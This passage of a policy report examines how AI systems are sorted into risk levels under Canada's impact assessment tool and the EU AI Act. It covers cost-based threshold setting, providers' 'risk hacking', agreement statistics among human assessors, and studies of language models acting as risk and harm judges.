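| Housing grant, one more safeguard point | 95 | 62 | 80.75 | 47.8 | II |
| Less risky system | 87 | 61 | 87 | 51.5 | III |
| Riskier system | 99 | 62 | 84.15 | 49.8 | II |

The first 61 safeguard points don't change the housing system's level, but the 62nd lowers it by one. This puts the housing system at a lower level than the less risky system. The claims system mentioned earlier had 29 safeguard points, so it got no deduction.

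The deduction changes a system's level only if its raw score is close enough to a cut-off. With whole-number scores, it moves systems scoring 44 to 49 from Level II to Level I, 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II, and 129 to 149 from Level IV to Level III. The range is widest at the top because 15 percent of a large score is more than 15 percent of a small one. Strong safeguards therefore most often lower the level of the highest-risk systems, for which misjudging the safeguards would do the most damage.

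A rating should give some credit for safeguards, because a department that adds an appeal process has made its system safer and would have less reason to add one if the rating ignored it. But the credit should depend on whether the safeguard addresses the harm that raised the score. In the Canadian tool, however, points for protecting privacy can help earn a deduction from a score that is high because of possible discrimination.

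Giving credit for safeguards can also lead to their removal. Suppose a Level III system must have a person check each decision. If the checks reduced the risk enough to move the system to Level II, where they aren't compulsory, the department could drop them and the risk would return. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat partly avoids this by ruling that carrying out the measures required at a level doesn't change the level. A department can change it only by completing a new assessment. But a new assessment counts whatever safeguards are then in place, so the problem could recur at the next review.

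The AI Act mostly separates setting the risk level from judging the safeguards. The hiring tool is high-risk because its use is listed in the Act, whatever safeguards the provider has added. The provider then has to reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level. This order makes more sense because safeguards can help a system pass without exempting it from the rule that requires them.

The new ban on intimate images is an exception because safeguards can move a system out of the banned level. The European Parliament and Council's amendment covers image generators that aren't meant to produce such images but foreseeably and repeatedly can. A provider may sell one only if it has reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse. The safeguards have to work against that specific harm, and the provider has to keep them in place for the system to remain legal.

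### Justifying a cut-off by the cost of mistakes

Canada's cut-offs divide the scale into four equal parts, but nothing in particular happens to people when a score passes 50 percent. A cut-off is better justified by the action it triggers. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, describes risk thresholds as markers that call for specific action, such as reducing the risk. On this view, a cut-off is in the right place if the action is worth taking above it but not below it.

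An assessor can make two mistakes at a cut-off. She can over-classify a harmless system, which costs money and may keep a useful product off the market. Or she can under-classify a dangerous one, which leaves people unprotected. Let C(over) and C(under) be the costs of these mistakes, and let p be the probability that the system really is high-risk. If she treats it as high-risk, she is wrong with probability 1 − p. If she doesn't, she is wrong with probability p. Treating it as high-risk has the lower expected cost when:

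(1 − p) × C(over) < p × C(under)

Solving for p gives the rule:

p > C(over) ÷ (C(over) + C(under))

If missing a high-risk system is nine times as bad as over-classifying a harmless one, the threshold for classifying a system as high-risk is a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 percent. At exactly 10 percent, the two choices have the same expected harm, since a 90 percent chance of a harm of 1 equals a 10 percent chance of a harm of 9. Only the ratio of the harms matters, so nobody has to express either of them in euros.

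| Cost of missing a high-risk system, compared with over-classifying a harmless one | Treat as high-risk above |
|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 80% |
| The same | 50% |
| 3 times as much | 25% |
| 9 times as much | 10% |
| 99 times as much | 1% |

The rule can select a risk level other than the most probable one. The ordinal regression described earlier rated one system as most probably medium-risk, with a 27 percent chance of being high-risk. If missing a high-risk system is nine times as bad as overrating a lower-risk one, the assessor should still treat this system as high-risk, because 27 percent is well above the 10 percent threshold. An assessor who always picks the most likely level implicitly treats both mistakes as equally bad.

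The probability, p, should be a central estimate. The cost ratio already accounts for the damage a missed system could do, so an assessor who used a cautious upper bound for p would count the same caution twice. Gasiola and colleagues note that someone keen to avoid unnecessary regulation could equally choose the lower bound, which would cancel the caution built into the ratio.

A score like Canada's is a percentage of points, not a probability, so an assessor needs reference cases before she can apply the rule to it. Suppose a panel has agreed on the proper risk level of 200 systems. It judged 2 of the 25 systems that scored from 40 to 44 percent to be high-risk (8 percent), and 4 of the 25 that scored from 45 to 49 percent (16 percent). If missing a high-risk system is nine times as bad as wrongly labeling a system high-risk, the cut-off should be at about 45 percent, where the share of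 high-risk systems passes 10 percent. The evidence for that exact cut-off is thin, since one more high-risk verdict in the lower group would raise its share to 12 percent and move the cut-off down.

For some systems, nobody can give a sensible probability of harm. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma for governments, which can act on weak evidence or wait for proof that may come too late. It presents a guide that recommends making society less vulnerable, limiting how far harm can spread and staying able to change course. The supermarket chain could follow this advice by trying the hiring tool in a few shops and keeping every application, so that a recruiter could reconsider the rejected ones if the tool turned out to be unfair. Such precautions reduce the harm done when a system's risk is classified too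 low, but a regulator still has to decide which systems to put on a list.

### Who bears the costs

Treating a failure to catch a dangerous hiring tool as nine times as bad as burdening a harmless one means accepting that nine providers may have to bear unnecessary duties to spare one group of applicants an unsafe tool. No study can show that this ratio is right. Evidence can show what the duties cost and how many people a missed system harms, but how much an unfair rejection matters compared with a provider's expenses is a political judgement. Gasiola and colleagues likewise call the choice of method for quantifying risk political.

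The two errors also harm different people. Over-classification costs the provider money and staff time, and its customers may pay higher prices. A small company may give up on a product that would have helped people, including applicants who would do better with careful software than with a tired recruiter. Under-classification mostly harms the applicants, who have no say in the risk level.

A provider that sets its own risk level will therefore tend to use the wrong ratio. Suppose the high-risk duties would cost it €100,000, while wrongly avoiding them would cause harm that a legislature values at €900,000. For the public, the threshold is 10 percent. But if the provider has only a 1 in 20 chance of having to pay for that harm, its own expected cost is €45,000. Its threshold is then 100,000 ÷ 145,000, or 69 percent, so it could expect to save money by calling its system harmless even if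 it thought the system was probably dangerous.

Fines and damages would have to total €18 million to bring the provider's threshold back to 10 percent if the chance of being caught stayed the same. Alternatively, the authorities could catch more cases. Under Article 80, a provider that corrects an honest mistake in time may avoid a fine. This is fair, but it also makes it cheaper to try a low classification first.

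### Sharp lines and risk hacking

Any threshold treats some nearly identical systems very differently. In Canada the difference can be a single safeguard point. In the EU it can be a date. If the hiring tool's provider sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can go on selling the same tool without the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. A rival that launches an identical tool a week later has to meet all of them. The first provider also has a reason to leave the design alone, even if a new one would treat former carers more fairly. (If public authorities are meant to use the system, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030.)

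Sharp lines between risk levels can be useful because everyone can see where they are, and officials can apply them without a long argument about each system. Speed limits have the same advantage, even though driving at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50. However, AI providers can often choose how to measure their risk, while drivers have no such choice about their speed.

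That freedom allows what Gasiola and colleagues call risk hacking. The hiring tool's provider could lower the tool's risk rating just by reporting the chance of harm per application instead of per year, or by multiplying its ratings on a different scale. Each choice is defensible by itself, so an authority would struggle to prove bad faith.

Category systems don't prevent this, because providers can adjust the description of a system instead of its score. Much in the AI Act depends on a system's intended purpose, which the provider states. A company might call its software an "application organiser" although recruiters use it to decide whom to interview. In Canada, a department that wants a lower level could look for a few easy safeguard points or leave difficult risk questions unanswered. Song and colleagues also worry that developers could game tests of AI models, so they recommend keeping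 the tests secure and up to date.

Gasiola and colleagues infer risk hacking from providers' incentives and don't measure how often it happens. The duties for the EU's high-risk list don't apply yet, so there is little practice to study. But the incentive is strong enough that a regulator shouldn't wait for proof before making risk hacking harder.

### Narrower exceptions, outside review and graded duties

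One remedy is to leave providers less to interpret. The rule on profiling does this well, because it is much easier to check whether a tool evaluates people than whether its risk is "significant". Similarly, under the amended rule on safety components, a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even if the provider says it is only for convenience. Legislators could add such a rule for hiring, so that no tool could qualify for the exception if it determined which applications a recruiter saw.

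Narrow exceptions leave more systems that are harmless in the high-risk class, and some critics think the requirements for that class are already too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment made mostly cosmetic changes and bought time. AI Law Wiki reports that the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE also thought the deal missed a chance to simplify the rules more deeply, while the consumer organisation BEUC thought it weakened key protections.

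The cost rule helps show what they disagree about. Suppose a listed use covers 1,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous. With no exception, the 900 harmless systems face unnecessary duties. An exception that frees 600 of them saves 600 units of cost. If each dangerous system it also frees costs 9 units, the exception is worthwhile as long as it frees no more than 66 of them. If each costs 30 units, it must free fewer than 20.

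Someone who favours a broad exception may therefore believe that few dangerous systems would escape, or may consider each escape less serious. Authorities could find out how many do escape by checking a random sample of the systems registered under Article 6(3), which is a good reason for having kept the register. Legislators should decide how serious each escape is. The critics are right that unnecessary duties are a real burden, but they would need a count from such a check to show that the exception should be wider.

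Outside review is another remedy, and it is most useful for uncertain cases. Suppose over-classification causes a loss of 1 unit, under-classification causes a loss of 9, and a review that always finds the right level costs the equivalent of 0.3. If p is the probability that a system is high-risk, treating it as lower-risk has an expected loss of 9p, and treating it as high-risk has an expected loss of 1 − p. Both are greater than 0.3 when p is between about 3 and 70 percent, so a regulator should order a review in that range and assign the level directly outside it. If a review costs 0.6, the range shrinks to between about 7 and 40 percent, and at 0.9 it disappears.

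Real reviewers make mistakes, and a reviewer whom the provider chooses and pays may share its preference for a low risk level. Reviewers also need to see how a system works, but providers may resist this to protect trade secrets. Song and colleagues therefore call for secure facilities where outsiders can test a system thoroughly without being able to copy it.

Graded duties lower the stakes at each line. A provider that faces €100,000 in costs for crossing a single line has a strong reason to argue about a borderline case. If the same duties come in four steps of €25,000, it gains much less by slanting its answers to stay below any one of them, and an honest mistake of one step does less damage. However, more lines create more borderline cases. Canada's four levels work roughly like this. Within its single high-risk class, the AI Act also scales some duties to a system's purpose and the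 risks it poses.

The 2026 amendment grades some duties by the size of the company instead. Small and medium-sized firms, and those slightly larger, may submit simpler technical documentation, and the Act scales their quality management requirements to their size. This answers part of the complaint about overburdening, since the same paperwork is a greater burden for a firm of ten people than for one of ten thousand. But the provider's size is a poor guide to the danger to applicants, because a firm of ten people can sell a hiring tool to a supermarket chain that receives 10,000 applications a year. The amendment still requires firms of every size to maintain the level of protection that the Act demands. A better way to spare small firms would be to give them free templates and testing, which would lower C(over) without raising C(under).

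## Whether human assessors reach the same level

A well-placed threshold is of little use if two assessors put the same system on different sides of it. The provider of the hiring tool might face all the high-risk duties under one assessor and none of them under another. Researchers measure how often assessors disagree by giving several people the same cases and comparing their ratings.

### Measuring agreement

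The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases that two assessors place at the same level. It can be misleading when one level is rare. Suppose two assessors each rate 100 systems as either high-risk or low-risk, and each calls 5 of them high-risk, but only 2 systems are on both lists. Their raw agreement is 94%, even though they agree on only 2 of the 8 systems that at least one of them called high-risk.

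| | Second assessor: high-risk | Second assessor: lower |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor: high-risk | 2 | 3 |
| First assessor: lower | 3 | 92 |

They agree on 94 percent of the systems. But if each had picked 5 systems at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) ÷ (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each assessor uses each level. Here P_e is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is 0.035 ÷ 0.095, or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each assessor had called 50 systems high-risk and they had still agreed on 94, kappa would be 0.88.

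The same gap between percent agreement and kappa appears in real data. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators sorted 300 records of AI incidents by how organisations had responded. For the category "conflict of interest protections", they agreed on 97 percent of the records, but kappa was only 0.17. One annotator put 3 records in the category and the other put 8, but they had only one record in common.

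*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains that when one level dominates, chance agreement comes close to observed agreement, so small changes in the ratings can change kappa a lot. If the two assessors had shared 3 high-risk systems instead of 2, kappa would have risen from 0.37 to 0.58. It therefore helps to report agreement for each level as well. The assessors matched on 4 of their 10 combined high-risk ratings (40 percent) and 184 of their 190 combined lower ratings (97 percent).

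Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, even though confusing "minimal" with "high" is worse than confusing "minimal" with "limited". Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the distance between the ratings:

κ_w = 1 − (average penalty observed ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

Weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the number of steps between the two ratings (linear weights) or by that number squared (quadratic weights). In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), two assessors scored 15 security controls, such as vulnerability scanning, from 0 to 3 in each of two software projects. They gave the same score 18 times out of 30, differed by one step 11 times, and differed by two steps once. The average quadratic penalty was 0.5, compared with about 1.84 expected by chance, so the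 quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.73. Kappa was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.41 without weights. By a common convention, 0.41 counts as "moderate" agreement and 0.73 as "substantial", so a reader needs to know which version a study used.

Small samples make kappa unstable. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored only seven items, and one more match would have raised their weighted kappa from 0.74 to 0.87. With more than two assessors, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Many treat 0.67 as the minimum for relying on the ratings.

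### How people classify the same system

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 38 people in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Twenty-six worked for organisations that develop or use AI in hiring, education, asylum, policing or public benefits. The other twelve were experts, such as academics and staff of human rights bodies. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly considered data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks, and some also checked for bias. For example, providers of systems that assess children's reading often failed to consider the right to education.

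People who discussed the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. A few gave reasons that have nothing to do with the AI Act's definition. One interviewee said a system wasn't high-risk because it didn't process personal data, and another said safeguards had ruled out any risk. Some relied on the Article 6(3) exception. One provider thought a reading assessment was only a narrow procedural task because it was a small part of a larger system, while a provider in education considered anything involving children and education high-risk.

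FRA doesn't report how often such disagreements occurred, and it warns that so few interviews can't represent all providers and deployers. The interviews ended in early 2025, more than a year before the European Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, so some of the confusion may have cleared up since.

An earlier experiment did measure the disagreement, using a draft of the Act. In *Tough Decisions?*, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2023) asked 16 people, seven of them with a legal background, to sort eight AI systems into the four risk levels. Four were obvious cases, such as a spam filter, and four were difficult, such as a system that detects a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep him driving. Each participant classified four systems unaided and four with a guide of 20 questions. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha.

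| | Obvious cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| With the guide | 0.44 | 0.09 |

Agreement was poor even on the obvious cases. The guide seems to have improved agreement on those and reduced it on the difficult ones, perhaps because every extra question that needs interpretation gives people another chance to disagree. Accuracy on the obvious cases also rose with the guide, from 21 correct answers out of 32 (65.6 percent) to 23 (71.9 percent), but a difference that small could easily be luck.

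Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five AI ethics experts about two open source systems. All five considered a program that ranks résumés high-risk, which is encouraging for anyone assessing the supermarket's tool. The other system analyses medical scans and also predicts body statistics from them. Three experts called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one couldn't tell. Two of the five said the documentation alone didn't support the rule that had made it high-risk. The experts had seen a classification program's output before they answered, so they might have disagreed more without it.

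### What confuses practitioners

*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) studied 78 employees of a large industrial company as they used a web tool that determines an AI system's risk level under the final Act from answers to a series of questions. Eleven classified a system from their own work while researchers watched, and 67 used the tool alone.

Participants had particular trouble with the term "safety component", partly because the Act defines it differently from the EU's machinery law. An engineer who knows the machinery definition might therefore choose the wrong risk level without noticing. Participants also struggled to tell whether one of 20 other EU product laws required an outside check of their system. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 had difficulty with at least one question, and nine mentioned this one.

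When answering the tool's questions about prohibited practices, several participants thought about how someone could misuse their system instead of what it was for, and so misclassified it. Others couldn't classify a system with confidence because it had many functions or was unfinished. The Commission's draft guidelines may help with general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the user who chooses a specific use for such a tool also defines its "intended purpose" in the legal sense.

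Schnitzer and colleagues measured difficulty and confidence. They didn't compare the resulting risk levels with correct answers or report whether different people would give the same system the same level. Their study is good evidence about which parts of the Act people find hard, but it can't show how often they get the level wrong. Confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy, since an engineer with the wrong definition of "safety component" may still feel confident.

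### Facts and judgements

Assessors agree much more about what a document contains than about what to conclude from it. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), two people classified 75 cases of AI use at Australian universities. They agreed on a question about disclosure in 88 percent of cases (kappa 0.82). When they had to choose one of five overall categories, such as "permitted with conditions" or "clearly prohibited", they agreed in 57 percent (kappa 0.40).

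Other studies found a similar pattern. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers scored what published reports document about the social impacts of AI models, and pairs of volunteers gave the same score 85 percent of the time. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 requirements of the AI Act. They agreed most about duties to keep documents and least about which requirements concern risks specific to AI, which takes more expert judgement to decide.

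Assessors should find it easier to agree on security than on ethics, because they can often check whether a particular file exists. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the two assessors gave the same score 60 percent of the time and came within one step 96.7 percent of the time. With only four possible scores, however, two people scoring at random would come within one step about 68 percent of the time if they used each score as often as these assessors did. Disagreements were concentrated where a document described a practice but no file proved that anyone followed it.

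Huang and colleagues also had their assessors rate only the strength of the controls, and set the impact of every attack at 2 out of 3. The 60 percent therefore doesn't cover severity, the part of an ethical assessment on which people have the most room to disagree.

Lawyers applying the Act itself agree somewhat more than chance would predict, but they still differ. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), six legal experts attended a training session before judging whether fictional high-risk systems complied with particular articles. Three experts rated each of the 120 descriptions from 1 (compliance very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). One credit-scoring system received a 1 and two 5s. Agreement across the ratings, measured by alpha, was 0.65, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions.

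Two studies from mental health show how much agreement between assessors depends on the question. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three clinicians sorted 20 posts into four levels of suicide risk and almost always agreed, with weighted kappas of 0.94 to 0.96. By contrast, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) asked three psychiatrists to use eight five-point scales, including the severity and likelihood of harm, to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages from people with mental health problems.

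Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. Agreement on the eight scales ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, with 0.19 for severity of harm and 0.16 for likelihood of harm. The two harm figures need some caution because the paper describes a score of 5 as the best result in one place and as the most harmful in another, but agreement was also poor on the other six scales. Clinicians have long experience judging how much danger a person is in, but much less judging what a chatbot should say to that person, and the work of assessing AI systems is usually closer to judging what a chatbot should say.

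### Why agreement varies by level

An assessor may rate dozens of ordinary systems a year and hardly any at the top level, so she gets little practice with the most serious cases and few chances to find her mistakes. The scarcity of top-level systems also makes her accuracy hard to measure. If she rates 10 top-level reference cases and gets 8 right, the 95 percent interval for her true accuracy runs from roughly 44 to 97 percent, so she might misjudge more than half of such systems or almost none. If she got 80 out of 100 right, the interval would be about 71 to 87 percent.

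An overall score can hide the problem. If the test also contained 190 minimal-risk systems and she got 186 right, her total accuracy would be 97 percent, but we would still know little about how well she assesses the systems that matter most.

Experts don't necessarily agree more on grave cases. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for replies that might punish behaviour linked to ADHD, a modest gap. The 272 AI experts in the survey described earlier showed the opposite pattern, agreeing far more on which groups were extremely vulnerable than on which were moderately vulnerable. An organisation therefore has to measure agreement among its own assessors at each risk level.

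The middle levels of a scale are often vaguely worded. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) points out that the Act sets out prohibited and high-risk uses explicitly but doesn't clearly define the difference between limited and minimal risk. An assessor can also miss a middle level in two directions, by rating a use too high or too low. In the Australian study, 26 of the 32 disagreements were about two boundaries. Sixteen were about whether a use was a "potential policy breach" or "clearly prohibited", and ten were about whether it was "indeterminate" or "permitted with conditions".

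Some of these disagreements matter far more than others. Suppose two pairs of assessors each rate 100 systems, and each pair differs by one level on 12 of them. The first pair's disagreements are between minimal and limited risk, and the second pair's are between limited and high risk. Both pairs have a raw agreement of 88 percent, and weighted kappa penalises each disagreement equally. But only the second pair disagrees about whether 12 providers have to meet the high-risk duties. An organisation should therefore also report how often its assessors place a system on the same side of each threshold.

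### Reference cases and joint scoring

Reference cases give assessors concrete examples to compare a new system with. The most useful ones fall just above or just below the threshold between two levels. For hiring software, one case might be a program that converts résumés to a standard format, and another a program that hides résumés without a certain keyword. Each case should come with a sentence explaining its level. Typical examples from the middle of a level are less useful because few assessors would misplace them.

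People want such examples. Participants in the Schnitzer study opened definitions and examples more often than other kinds of help. Only 9 percent looked up an expert's contact details, although participants rated having an expert available very highly.

Some evidence links practice examples to high agreement. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight raters worked through two practice examples and then assessed security threats to a payment system for AI agents. They answered 21 narrower questions about each threat instead of choosing a severity band themselves, and the researchers calculated the band from their answers. It matched the original rater's band in 92.5 percent of 120 ratings. Nobody rated the threats without the practice examples, so the agreement might be due more to the narrow questions, or to the subject being fairly measurable.

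In a joint scoring session, assessors rate the same cases separately, compare their ratings and explain the differences. They then clarify the criteria and separately rate new cases. The new cases are essential, because agreement on cases the group has just discussed may only mean that some assessors deferred to others.

The evidence for these sessions is disappointing. The psychiatrists in the Jafari study had a 90-minute session with practice ratings and group discussion, but their agreement was still poor. The lawyers in *AIReg-Bench* also had training, and their agreement reached only 0.65. Neither study included an untrained group, so neither shows how much the training helped. For the supermarket chain, a session with five assessors would take less than a day of staff time in total and would probably expose misread questions, but it wouldn't guarantee that the assessors agree.

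### Written rationales and recorded disagreement

A written rationale lets someone else check the reason for a rating. The FRA interviewee who thought a system couldn't be high-risk without personal data had made a mistake that a reviewer could quickly correct. If he had only ticked "not high-risk", a reviewer wouldn't have seen the mistake.

It is less clear that writing a rationale improves the rating itself. Participants in the Schnitzer study liked explaining their answers in a text box, but the explanations had no effect on the result. In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (2024), a longer account of their experiment, Hanif and colleagues report that the guide let people justify decisions they had made intuitively. That is useful for an audit, but a tidy rationale may have played no part in the decision. Assessors could write their reasons before choosing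 a level, though none of these studies tested whether that helps.

When assessors still disagree, an organisation can record the disagreement instead of forcing a single answer. Huang and colleagues recommend writing down the lowest and highest impact that stakeholders consider plausible, using the highest in official summaries, and repeating the analysis with the lowest to see whether the result changes. If the hiring tool is high-risk with both estimates, assessors can postpone the argument about severity.

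An average or a majority vote hides disagreement among assessors. The credit-scoring system that received a 1 and two 5s has a median of 5, which suggests that it complies, even though one of the three lawyers thought this very unlikely. A majority vote classifies the medical imaging program as "high-risk" and leaves out one expert's view that the law bans it outright. Before relying on either result, the chain would want to know why the dissenter disagreed.

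### Errors and differences in values

An assessor who made an error will usually change her rating once she learns the fact or rule she missed. A disagreement about values remains even when both assessors accept the same facts and read the rules the same way. If two assessors disagree about the former carers who get a low score for every vacancy, the remedy depends on why they disagree.

| Why they disagree | Kind of disagreement | What could settle it |
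|---|---|---|
| One doesn't know that every shop uses the same tool | Missed fact | Telling her |
| One thinks the AI Act covers only fully automatic decisions | Misread rule | Showing her the Act |
| One thinks the tool wrongly rejects 2 percent of carers, the other 10 percent | Uncertain fact | Having someone read a sample of applications |
| One considers repeated exclusion degrading, the other an ordinary disappointment | Values | A reasoned decision by someone accountable, after hearing from carers |

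Readers often can't tell from ratings alone which kind of disagreement assessors have. One of Jafari and colleagues' scales measured how clearly a chatbot reply stated its own limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another gave 170 replies a 4, including 163 that the first had given a 2. Someone who saw only these numbers might conclude that one of the psychiatrists had misunderstood the scale.

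The interviews revealed a different reason. The stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only to replies that reminded the user that an AI, not a professional, had written them. The more lenient one was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both positions are reasonable, and more practice with the scale wouldn't have resolved the disagreement.

An organisation could still get the two psychiatrists to give the same ratings by adding a criterion that every reply must include an explicit reminder. That would make the scale more reliable, but only because somebody had chosen one of the two positions in advance. The organisation should make that choice visible so that people who hold the other view can object.

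A consistent leaning doesn't prove a difference in values either. Two of the six lawyers in *AIReg-Bench* leaned in opposite directions, and without them alpha would have risen from 0.65 to 0.79. They may have disagreed about how much proof a provider owes the public, or one may have misread the scale. Their written justifications may show which. Another check is to give an assessor the same case again a few months later. If she changes her rating without new information or a change of mind about what matters, the difference is noise.

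Some value questions are not for the assessor to decide. An assessor who thinks the AI Act is too strict on hiring software can campaign to change it, but she still has to rate the supermarket chain's hiring tool as high-risk. When the law leaves a question open, such as how severe repeated exclusion is, the chain could publish the range of assessors' ratings and have a named manager choose one and give reasons.

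If three of five assessors rate the harm to carers as grave, that doesn't make it 60 percent likely to be grave, so the manager shouldn't use that figure as a probability in the cost rule for setting thresholds. Reading more applications could change an estimate of how many carers the tool rejects unfairly, but it may not help settle a dispute about how grave the harm is between assessors who already agree on that number.

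## Language models as assessors

A language model can apply the same written criteria to thousands of cases in a day, far more than a team of human assessors could. Researchers have tested models on two rating tasks. In one, the model reads a description of an AI system and assigns a legal risk level. In the other, it rates how harmful an AI system's written output is, such as a chatbot's reply. Researchers call a model that rates another system's output a judge.

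### From written criteria to a rating

Someone first has to define what each rating means. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) does this for chatbot replies to people in a mental health crisis. A group that included psychologists and people with lived experience defined five ratings, from harmful (1) to fully appropriate (5), for each of six kinds of crisis. If someone mentions suicidal thoughts, a reply that changes the subject gets a 2. A reply that shows empathy but leaves out safety steps, such as a crisis line, gets a 3. To get a 5, a reply must also check for immediate danger and offer local help.

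The prompt gives the judge the person's message, the kind of crisis, the chatbot's reply and the five descriptions that apply. The judge returns a number and a short explanation. Experts then rate a sample of the replies using the same criteria, and the researchers compare the two sets of ratings.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues also had four experts and three models sort 206 messages by type of crisis. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.55, and the best model's average kappa with the experts was 0.65. When the models repeated the task, their agreement with themselves ranged from 0.86 to 0.94. A model this consistent adds little random noise but repeats its mistakes.

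### Assigning a risk level under the AI Act

The *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* tests whether a model can identify an AI system's legal risk level. Its designers turned the Act's rules on banned and high-risk systems into flowcharts and wrote one prompt for each of the four levels. A language model then generated 339 fictional AI systems from these prompts. Each entry gives a role (provider or deployer), a field, a type, input data and an intended use. An entry for the hiring tool might read: provider; recruitment; ranking software; résumés and questionnaires; lists applicants by their resemblance to past employees.

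To demonstrate the benchmark, the designers tested a program built on Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small model. The program searches the Act for relevant articles and adds them to the model's prompt, which calls for a one-word answer.

| Risk level | Systems | Share that the model found | Share of its answers at this level that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% |
| High | 86 | 88% | 82% |
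| Limited | 84 | 88% | 51% |
| Minimal | 99 | 29% | 97% |

The model classified 71 percent of the systems correctly. The percentages imply that it called about 145 systems limited-risk when only 84 were, and that at least 50 of the extra ones were minimal-risk. These mistakes matter less than those at the high-risk threshold. Of the 156 systems that belonged above that threshold, the model placed at most 18 below it. The designers suggest that larger models, or models that reason before they answer, would do better.

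These results may not hold for real systems. The correct answer for each invented system is taken to be the risk level named in the prompt that produced it, and the designers say legal experts still need to check the answers. One system labelled high-risk manipulates social media content to influence how people vote. The designers admit this could count as a prohibited practice, so a model could be marked wrong for a defensible answer. The benchmark also defines limited risk partly by Article 10 of the Act, although that article sets data rules for high-risk systems. This may have made the levels even harder to tell apart.

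Invented systems are also easier to classify than real ones. The prompt for prohibited systems specified clear violations, and one result was a tool that nudges shoppers to buy expensive products "without their conscious awareness". A real provider would probably describe it as personalised in-store audio. A better test would use providers' own documents and have several lawyers classify each system before the model does.

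### Agreement with clinicians

Most of the evidence on rating harm comes from mental health. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested an evaluation method called VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations. Language models played people at various levels of suicide risk, and ordinary chatbots replied. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five questions, such as whether the chatbot noticed the danger and whether it guided the person to human help. The possible ratings were "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant". The language model acting as judge used the same rating form.

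Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge, GPT-4o, and the clinicians' majority view. The judge and the clinicians agreed most closely when the simulated person was at imminent risk, although only 18 percent of the clinicians' risk ratings were at that level. It may be easier to see what the chatbot should have done when the person is in obvious danger. However, the four models that Bentley and colleagues tried as judges identified only 77 to 85 percent of the cases in which the clinicians saw a high potential for harm.

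The 0.81 doesn't mean the judge was better than a clinician. A majority view contains less random error than one person's view, so almost any competent rater will agree with the majority more often than with an individual. When Bentley and colleagues counted the judge as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as without it. They work for Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH. All the clinicians also worked there and had trained together on the criteria, so clinicians from elsewhere might agree less.

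*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Its judge matched the clinicians' agreed answer on 94.2 percent of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4 percent. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge was more consistent than the clinicians.

But a judge no better than one clinician could have produced almost the same result. Suppose each item has two possible answers and clinicians make mistakes independently. If two of them agree on 89.4 percent of items, each must be right about 94.4 percent of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 99.1 percent of the time. A judge as accurate as one clinician would then match the majority on about 93.6 percent of items. Vowels and colleagues also used the same 151 transcripts to calibrate and validate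 the judge, which may have raised its score. Agreement was lower on how severe a person's risk was, at 82.5 percent for the judge and 75.3 percent between clinicians.

### High agreement with a low kappa

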